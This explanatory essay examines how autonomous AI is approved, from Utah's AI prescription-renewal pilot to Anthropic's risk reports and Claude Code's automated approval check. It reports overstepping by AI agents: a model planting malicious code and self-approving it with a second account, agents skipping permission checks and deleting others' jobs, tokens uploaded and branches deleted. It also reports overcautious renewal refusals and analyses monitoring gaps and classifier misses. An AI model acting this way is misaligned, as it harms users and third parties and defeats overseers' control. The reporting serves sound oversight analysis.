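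A committee considering a retinal test would first check how many of the hospital's patients already see an eye specialist. If 90% do, results from clinics where only half do are a poor guide to how much the test would help. The committee would also check that the hospital has the right camera and that its patients resemble those in the trial. It could then run the software for a few months without anyone acting on the results, and compare those results with specialists' diagnoses.

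Before the software sends results to patients, the committee should decide who will follow up referrals, what would make the hospital switch the software off, and who is liable for a wrong result. Liability is a particular problem with autonomous tests, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs can't check the result. The maker of IDx-DR accepted responsibility for the software's diagnostic errors and carried malpractice insurance. The hospital would still be responsible for its own mistakes, such as losing a referral.

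Monitoring is difficult because missed disease is rare among negative results. With the earlier figures, about 1.5% of patients cleared by the software have the disease. If a specialist rechecks 50 negative results a month, the hospital can expect to find about one missed case. If the software's sensitivity fell from 87% to 75%, the expected number would rise only to about 1.5, and the hospital would take many months to notice. The committee can get earlier warnings by tracking the shares of patients referred and photographs rejected, though neither directly measures missed disease.

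Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, only 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Most such models advise staff rather than act alone, and testing may have become more common since 2023. But a hospital that has never tested an advisory model has little experience to help it evaluate an autonomous one.

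### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company followed a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

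Doctronic's patients use a website, so no hospital committee had to approve the system. It is unclear whether the FDA should have reviewed it. Doctronic's executives consider the system part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The executives wouldn't say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

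The state's contract therefore has to cover much of what both decisions would. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the signed terms. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Unclear or complicated cases go to a doctor.

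The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review each decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The system gains autonomy in the second phase, when a doctor can still discover a mistake but may be too late to stop the patient from taking the drug.

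Even a perfect record in 250 cases would be consistent with dangerous errors in up to 1.2% of cases. Those 250 might also be mostly prescriptions for blood pressure pills, which would prove little about blood thinners. The state later tightened this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own and the office's approval before it can advance.

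#### Which drugs, and whose liability

The pilot covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also lists drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring as excluded, but the contract's list of covered drugs includes metformin and levothyroxine, which doctors commonly monitor with blood tests. The memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin as an example of useful information that the pharmacy database lacks.

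After criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from its list, and the drug has since come off. The office also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a doctor after about 90 days. As with SEDASYS, these safeguards make the service safer but reduce the time it saves.

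Companies in Utah's pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and a licensed doctor's name appears on each prescription. Patients keep their right to sue. But the office found a statement in Doctronic's terms of service that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice," along with a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

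#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes results from the first five months, when doctors still reviewed everything. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91%. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The system declined to renew the other 28%, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions too cautious.

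Out of 1,000 requests, that would mean 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of them. About 87 other patients would be sent to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% approval rate is biased upward. Second doctors reviewed only cases the first had questioned, so their opinions could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the reviewer might not know about it either. The state has begun an independent review, which could help address the reviewers' ties to Doctronic, but it will need patients' medical records to find what the system missed.

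The choice of measure could decide whether a system gets more autonomy. Another Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's software treats acne, requires at least 95% agreement with doctors before it can advance. Doctronic has a different contract, but its results would fail that test on the measure that gives 91% agreement and pass on the one that gives 97%.

About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The absence of incidents was weak evidence that the system would be safe without doctors' approval, since doctors had approved every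 renewal.

#### The critics and the state's replies

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They worried that it could automatically renew drugs that had become unsafe because of side effects or interactions. The board's head, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that outside medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This is a good argument against an immediate suspension, but it doesn't answer the board's concern about later phases. The board is only advisory, so the officials who could accept the risk didn't need its consent. They have since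 formed a working group with the board and now present new proposals to it.

Critics also object that the system can renew a prescription without the patient's full medical record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient received, but not a recent diagnosis or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. The office replied that many ordinary renewals are approved with little more information. Doctors often approve them from a queue, and Utah pharmacists can give emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The office also cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring a record might exclude the people who most need the service.

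This is a fair point about the baseline, but the office conceded that it isn't a complete defence. A pharmacist may know the patient, and recent test results matter most in long-term illness. The office recommended a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would note why any of them declined.

The office bases its case for the benefit partly on an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. The pilot could prevent only a small part of these deaths. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share would be about 1,250 deaths a year. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting prescriptions, including their cost, which leaves about 375. Expired prescriptions would account for only some of those, and many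 patients with expired prescriptions would have renewed them another way.

Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, doesn't oppose AI prescribing but thinks the systems should meet rigorous standards like those for human doctors. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care appointments in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. That is weaker support than IDx-DR had, because the study tested a different task and the company's founders were among its authors. The state says the pilot will produce the missing evidence under supervision. This is reasonable while doctors approve each renewal, but patients will bear more of the risk in the later phases.

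In October, Utah approved three more health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One of them, Nolla Health's system, may choose a new acne treatment rather than only renew an old one. The state limits it to creams and similar treatments for adults with milder acne, and two doctors must approve each early prescription. A serious adverse event would pause its autonomy and return every case to human review.

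## How AI companies justify developing and deploying more autonomous models

AI companies can build and sell more autonomous models without the kind of approval the FDA requires for new drugs. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require the largest developers to explain how they manage severe risks, but the developers still decide which of those risks are worth taking.

AI companies decide whether a model's autonomy justifies the risk when they train it, when they let their own staff use it, and when they release it. Internal use can be as dangerous as release, because a company's own agents write its code, run its experiments and help train its next models. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it makes these decisions.

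### From an implied pause to Risk Reports

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, defining levels of capability and the safeguards each required. The company called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would stop if it couldn't put those measures in place. But Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that from the policy's second version on, a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones.

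Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

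The second reason had already come up in practice. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that ruling out this capability was becoming hard and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Version 3 replaced that threshold with a higher one.

Anthropic still promises to take some measures regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It now recommends but does not promise stronger measures for the whole industry, including security good enough to stop a government from stealing a model. It also publishes a list of non-binding safety goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it is continuing to develop and deploy its models. In April it added that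 it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as any company is.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they think the change makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing a high risk in a report won't cause as much alarm as a pause would have.

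### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, covers four kinds of catastrophic risk and rates all of them low or very low. It then lists the benefits of having Anthropic among the leading AI companies. The company counts only benefits that it thinks the rest of the industry wouldn't have provided:

- It puts extra effort into especially useful applications. For example, it gives nonprofits discounts of 70% to 75%.
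- It makes safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy and for governments to require.
- It tells the public and policymakers about AI's capabilities and dangers, with more credibility than an outsider would have.

Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep it in a position to do these things. It did not quantify any of the benefits. It also acknowledged that its progress may speed up the whole industry, for instance when competitors train their models on Claude's output, and called this a meaningful caveat to its low ratings.

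Anthropic is right to define the baseline by leaving out what the industry would have done anyway. But it compares being a leading AI company with no longer being one, when the decision at hand is usually much smaller, such as whether to release a model now or in three months with better safeguards. A short delay would give up few of the benefits on the list, so those benefits can't justify refusing to wait. The company that compared a fully autonomous agent only with one that needs approval for every step made the same mistake.

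Anthropic has shown that there are options between withholding a model and releasing it to everyone. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company used Claude Mythos Preview heavily in April but released it only to certain customers because the model was skilled at hacking. About two months later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with more safeguards, and the company was still among the leading AI companies.

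### When the board and the trust must approve

A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must also approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk one AI company adds, given what its competitors are already doing.

Anthropic's management can proceed without approval from the board and the trust if the company finds that a danger is low in absolute terms. It needs their approval if the company finds that the danger is high but that other companies would create most of it anyway. The extra check is sensible because almost any company could use that argument to excuse almost any risk. But management can avoid the check by rating the danger "low" in the report it writes.

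An outside review is compulsory only if a model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report has significant redactions. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. Since the end of April, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and to veto Anthropic's choice of reviewer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested a review for the August report.

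### What changed in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is 186 pages long and covers models up to July 15. The ratings moved as follows:

| Risk | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages its users or developers | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automates research too quickly for society to cope | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| AI helps to make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
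| AI helps to make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The first row covers misalignment, when a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend or wouldn't accept. Anthropic raised this rating mainly because of a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test, in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

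The worst case was a model's attempt to plant malicious code in a public software project, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The model hid the code inside a real bug fix and used a second account to approve its own change.

The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate of 9 in 43 doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic thought its formal argument probably still supported a rating of "very low". It was right to raise the rating anyway, because a surprise this large is evidence that some assumption in the argument may be wrong. Hacking is not one of the four risks the policy tracks.

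The rating for known weapons rose after Anthropic found that it had mistakenly let about 50,000 people who worked for its data suppliers use its models for eleven months without the filters that block dangerous biology. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

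Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic uses both heavily for coding and other work but has no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Before staff could use Model 2 widely, Anthropic briefly reviewed it and tried it first in places with better controls. As thezvi notes, such a review has to rely mostly on tests of earlier versions of the model, and a longer one might make more sense if internal use poses the greatest danger.

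The August report again concludes that Anthropic's work passes a cost-benefit test. Its list of benefits now includes the delayed release of Mythos and the company's refusal to allow certain military uses of its models.

### The agents nobody was watching

In February, Anthropic described two situations to show how the risk of sabotage depends on autonomy. If people review everything a model does and the model can't reliably do complex work, serious sabotage is very unlikely. If models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, serious sabotage becomes "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well the company monitors them.

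Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the company's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that failures have become less likely and that going without agents now means giving up more, but it accepts that the possible damage also keeps growing. Expected losses can therefore rise even as failures become rarer. For example, if failures become ten times rarer but each does twenty times as much damage, the expected loss doubles.

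In one failure from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's use of AI or monitor it automatically. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these weren't monitored either. One of them deleted many jobs, which are programs that people were running on the computers. Anthropic discovered the failure through these deletions.

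Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company can't be sure because it has no record to check. Anthropic says new controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks.

The episode seems to have done modest damage. It matters more for its implications for the risk rating, because Anthropic's argument that the risk is low relies partly on monitoring to catch a model that is misbehaving covertly. A clean record from the monitored agents is no evidence about the unmonitored ones, which were working where a bad agent could have done the most harm.

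Monitoring also missed attacks by Anthropic's models on three real websites during tests that accidentally gave the models internet access. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind the higher rating all happened in a category of activity of which Anthropic monitored only 0.2%. If three incidents left one record each, a monitor that samples 0.2% of records would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing any of them. If each left 500 records, the chance would be about 95%, though the monitor would still have to recognize what it saw. Light sampling can work for long misbehaviour but is nearly useless for a single destructive command.

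At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that it had paused some riskier training for several weeks. The company can evidently manage a limited pause, even without a policy that requires one.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) rely on thresholds. Each company names capabilities that could lead to severe harm, tests its models for them, and requires safeguards once a model has any of them. The table compares how the three companies deal with models that can do AI research, the capability most closely tied to autonomy.

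| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Management, with the board and the trust if the case rests on marginal risk | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees it | An internal governance body |
| Threshold for AI research | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | "High": AI helps each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": AI can improve itself without people | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace a whole research team |
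| What crossing it requires | Work towards published safety goals, and an explanation in the Risk Report | Stronger security at "High"; safeguards during development at "Critical" | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Are benefits weighed? | Yes, in words | No step for it | No step for it |

OpenAI's and Google's rules resemble a fixed ceiling on risk, while Anthropic's resembles a rule that accepts a risk if the benefits are greater. A ceiling is harder to argue away when a company badly wants to release a model. But it ignores the harm done by waiting, and a company that thinks a delay would be harmful may be tempted to conclude that its model is just below the ceiling.

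Thresholds can still change what a company does. Axios reported that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI has since released models in that series.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed, say publicly what it is doing, and judge that relaxing its requirements won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the other company. Google has said that the value of some safeguards depends on whether other companies adopt them.

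### Marginal risk as a game between two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to build a more dangerous model or hold back. If they make the same choice, each gets a market position worth 10. If only one proceeds, its position is worth 14 and the other's is worth 6. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 1% if both hold back, 4% if one proceeds and 5% if both do.

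If both hold back, each company's payoff is 10 minus 1% of 100, or 9. The other payoffs follow in the same way, with company A's first:

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 9, 9 | 2, 10 |
| **A proceeds** | 10, 2 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by proceeding and 9 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets 5 by proceeding and 2 by holding back. A therefore does better to proceed in either case, and so does B. Both proceed and get 5, although each would get 9 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

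If the probability of catastrophe is 1% when neither of two companies proceeds, 4% when one does, and 5% when both do, each company can accurately report that it adds only one percentage point, given that the other is proceeding. Together they add four points, but their two reports account for only two of them. For this reason it is valuable that Anthropic also estimates absolute risk, which it defines as the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own.

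Now suppose that each company puts the cost of a catastrophe at 200, perhaps because it counts more of the harm to other people:

| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | −2, 6 |
| **A proceeds** | 6, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each company would now hold back if it knew that the other would, because it would get 8 instead of 6. But if it expects the other to proceed, it will proceed too, because it would get 0 instead of −2. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. With these numbers, each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

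Proceeding is worth 4 in market position, whatever the other company does. It raises the risk of a catastrophe by three percentage points if the other company holds back and by one if the other proceeds. Both companies will therefore proceed if they rate the harm of a catastrophe below about 133 on the same scale, and both will hold back if they rate it above 400. Between those values, each will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same.

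Two companies that would otherwise race can agree to hold back if each can check on the other. With the first set of payoffs, a company that breaks the agreement gets 10 until the other finds out and starts racing too, and then 5. It gains by cheating only if it goes unnoticed for more than 80% of the period. The inspections can be imperfect, but the threat to resume the race has to be believable, and every company able to build such a model has to take part.

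In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could verify any promise to slow down. Anthropic said it would give this access whether or not the other companies did.

A law would also work. In the first game, fining a company more than 3 for proceeding would make holding back its better choice, whatever the other company did. Williams and Freund argued that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since said that transparency alone is not enough and asked for measures that directly reduce the risks.

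Anthropic's argument goes further than this game by claiming that a careful company at the front makes the race safer, so its marginal risk might even be negative. If its presence reduced the probability of catastrophe from 4% to 3.5%, it should proceed as long as the other company does. That could be true, but every company can believe that it is the careful one. The claim needs evidence that competitors have copied Anthropic's practices. There is some, since 11 other companies adopted policies modelled on the first Responsible Scaling Policy or similar to it. But Anthropic's influence could also make the race more dangerous if they now copy its decision to drop its commitment to pause.

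### What METR found

The most obvious objection to these justifications is that the company weighing the benefits against the risks also profits from the decision. Williams and Freund compare this to grading one's own homework. Anthropic's best reply is that it has let METR, the nonprofit that ran the programming trials, check some of its work.

METR's first review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found in May that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about automated research in the February report. The company had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before being able to automate it fully. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" risk rating, but it agreed because of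 other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the August rating for misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

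This kind of low risk won't last as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic, a 0.1% chance of being capable of it, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The combined risk is 1 in 200,000. If the next model has a 10% chance of being capable of it and the other odds stay the same, the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. To bring the risk back down, the company would have to cut the model's chance of getting past the safeguards from 50% to 0.5%. Because Anthropic's business is to make models more capable, its case for low risk has to rely increasingly on the safeguards, which METR found to be the weakest part of that case.

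In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined that section of the August report and agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning, though Anthropic believed they had not.

These reviews show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but it still has little power. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave METR much more access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check most of the reasoning behind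 them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR works in a building that also hosts staff from AI companies, some of its employees have close friends at those companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside. This description of METR's position is fair, and the ties are a reason to treat its favourable findings with more caution. They also make its unfavourable findings more credible, because a reviewer with friends at a company has little reason to exaggerate its faults.

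### Benefits without numbers and thresholds that move

Anthropic has not quantified its benefits, so nobody can check whether they outweigh its risks. Anthropic says the risks are low enough for a rough comparison, and that it may discuss the benefits in more detail if the risks grow. Some benefits, such as better-informed policymakers, are also hard to quantify, and a made-up figure could be worse than none.

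Still, Anthropic has roughly estimated some of the harm. It says a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the figure is $200 billion, a company that raises the annual chance by 0.01 percentage points adds $2 billion in expected damage a year. Anthropic could compare that with the plausible value of the benefits on its list. As with an agent's unknown error rate, it could also calculate how large the added risk would have to be to outweigh those benefits.

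Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times. In February it replaced the one for AI research, and in April it clarified that the new one meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not just in researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. That month it also delayed a safety goal, postponing the first phase of an ambitious security project from May 15 to September 30 so that its staff could work on another goal first.

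Some of these changes are improvements. A company should change a threshold when it learns that the threshold measures the wrong thing, and Williams and Freund welcome the revisions for that reason. Thezvi accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger reasons for changing one when a model is about to cross it, even if keeping the rule has serious drawbacks. A threshold is valuable because it is set before anyone knows which model it will delay.

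Anthropic could keep most of that value by testing each new model against both the old and new thresholds for a year after any change, and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the change had allowed a model that the old threshold would have blocked.

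## How a coding agent came to act without step-by-step approval

Anthropic also has to decide how much its customers' agents may do without asking. In March 2026 it offered Claude Code users an automated check that approves or blocks the agent's actions for them. In August it made the check the default on individual and team plans.

### Four ways to control Claude Code

Anthropic calls the check auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares it with the three options users already had when it launched.

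| Option | What the agent can do without asking | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Read files and take other low-risk actions | Constant interruptions, which people learn to click through |
| Isolation | Anything inside a sealed-off part of the computer (a sandbox) | Users must configure each new capability, and many tasks need outside access |
| No checks | Everything | No protection |
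| Automated check | Everything the check doesn't block | Some dangerous actions get through |

Anthropic's log of its own agents' misbehaviour shows why running agents without checks is risky. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computer cluster, and a third tried to alter a production database. Anthropic blames overeagerness, meaning the agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

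### Signs that approval had become a habit

People who repeatedly see the same kind of request tend to stop reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its August figures.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Anthropic found better evidence of inattention in users' other behavior. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed but only 3% of its individual requests, so they were willing to object when they had something substantial to read. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with no permission checks.

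Researchers outside the company found a similar habit in a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*). Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share among less careful reviewers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review doesn't make up for careless approval, because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code.

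The developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. These are self-reports from volunteers, and heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

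### The check and its first test

Low-risk actions, such as reading files, go ahead without the check. A language model compares every other proposed action with what the user asked for and with a list of more than 20 rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the company and weakening security. The model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to approve something dangerous.

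If the check blocks an action, Claude Code receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also collected 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and the check missed 17% of these, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

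The check has two stages. The first is quick and missed only 6.6% of the dangerous actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, a session would reach its 20th wrong block after about 235 actions, and the user would have to approve every action again. The second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags, so a session can run for about 5,000 actions before that happens. Anthropic accepted that the two stages together would miss more dangerous actions than the first alone, because this kept the check usable. The designers of the F-16's collision avoidance system made a similar choice.

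The sample of 52 is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It is also biased, because Anthropic found these cases when an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic said the check was a big improvement for people who had been using no checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully approved every action. At that point, Anthropic left the choice to users.

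### The studies behind the August decision

Before changing the default, Anthropic wanted to know how the check compared with people's actual behavior. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

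Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's performance did not change with the length of the session.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session was and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

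The benefit was speed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's article about three customers, reports that in companies that had adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program), and that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests waiting in the morning, produced while he was asleep and unable to approve its actions.

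### What each kind of review is worth

Under the formula for prior review, a check is worth the error rate times the catch rate times the loss per error. Suppose 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous and causes a $20,000 loss if it goes ahead. With no check, the expected loss is $2 per action. Reviewers who catch 13.6% of dangerous actions prevent about $0.27 of that loss, while a check that catches 89% prevents about $1.78.

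The error rate and the loss are assumptions, but the automated check averts about 6.5 times as much loss whatever their values. They do affect whether a prompt is worth the user's time. If a developer's time costs $72 an hour, or 2 cents a second, a prompt that averts $0.27 of loss is worth less than 14 seconds of attention.

Anthropic could have kept the prompts and added the check, but judging by its own figures, this would probably have achieved little. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. Keeping the prompts alongside the check would therefore prevent only about one more cent of harm per action, which is the cost of half a second of a developer's time.

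Autonomy also lets an agent take more actions, which creates more chances for harm. In this example, the remaining expected loss per action is $1.73 with prompts and $0.22 with the check, so an agent with the check would have to take almost eight times as many actions to reach the same total expected loss. A 25% increase in output is far below that, though agents that run all night could bring some users closer to it.

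### How far the evidence can be trusted

Anthropic designed or commissioned most of these studies, and it benefits if customers give its agents longer tasks. The gap in the tester study is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the setting was artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager agent's mistakes can look like ordinary work, so both people and the check could perform worse in real use.

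The comparison of flagged sessions has a different weakness, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so agents in the sessions with manual approval may have had more access to systems they could damage, such as production databases.

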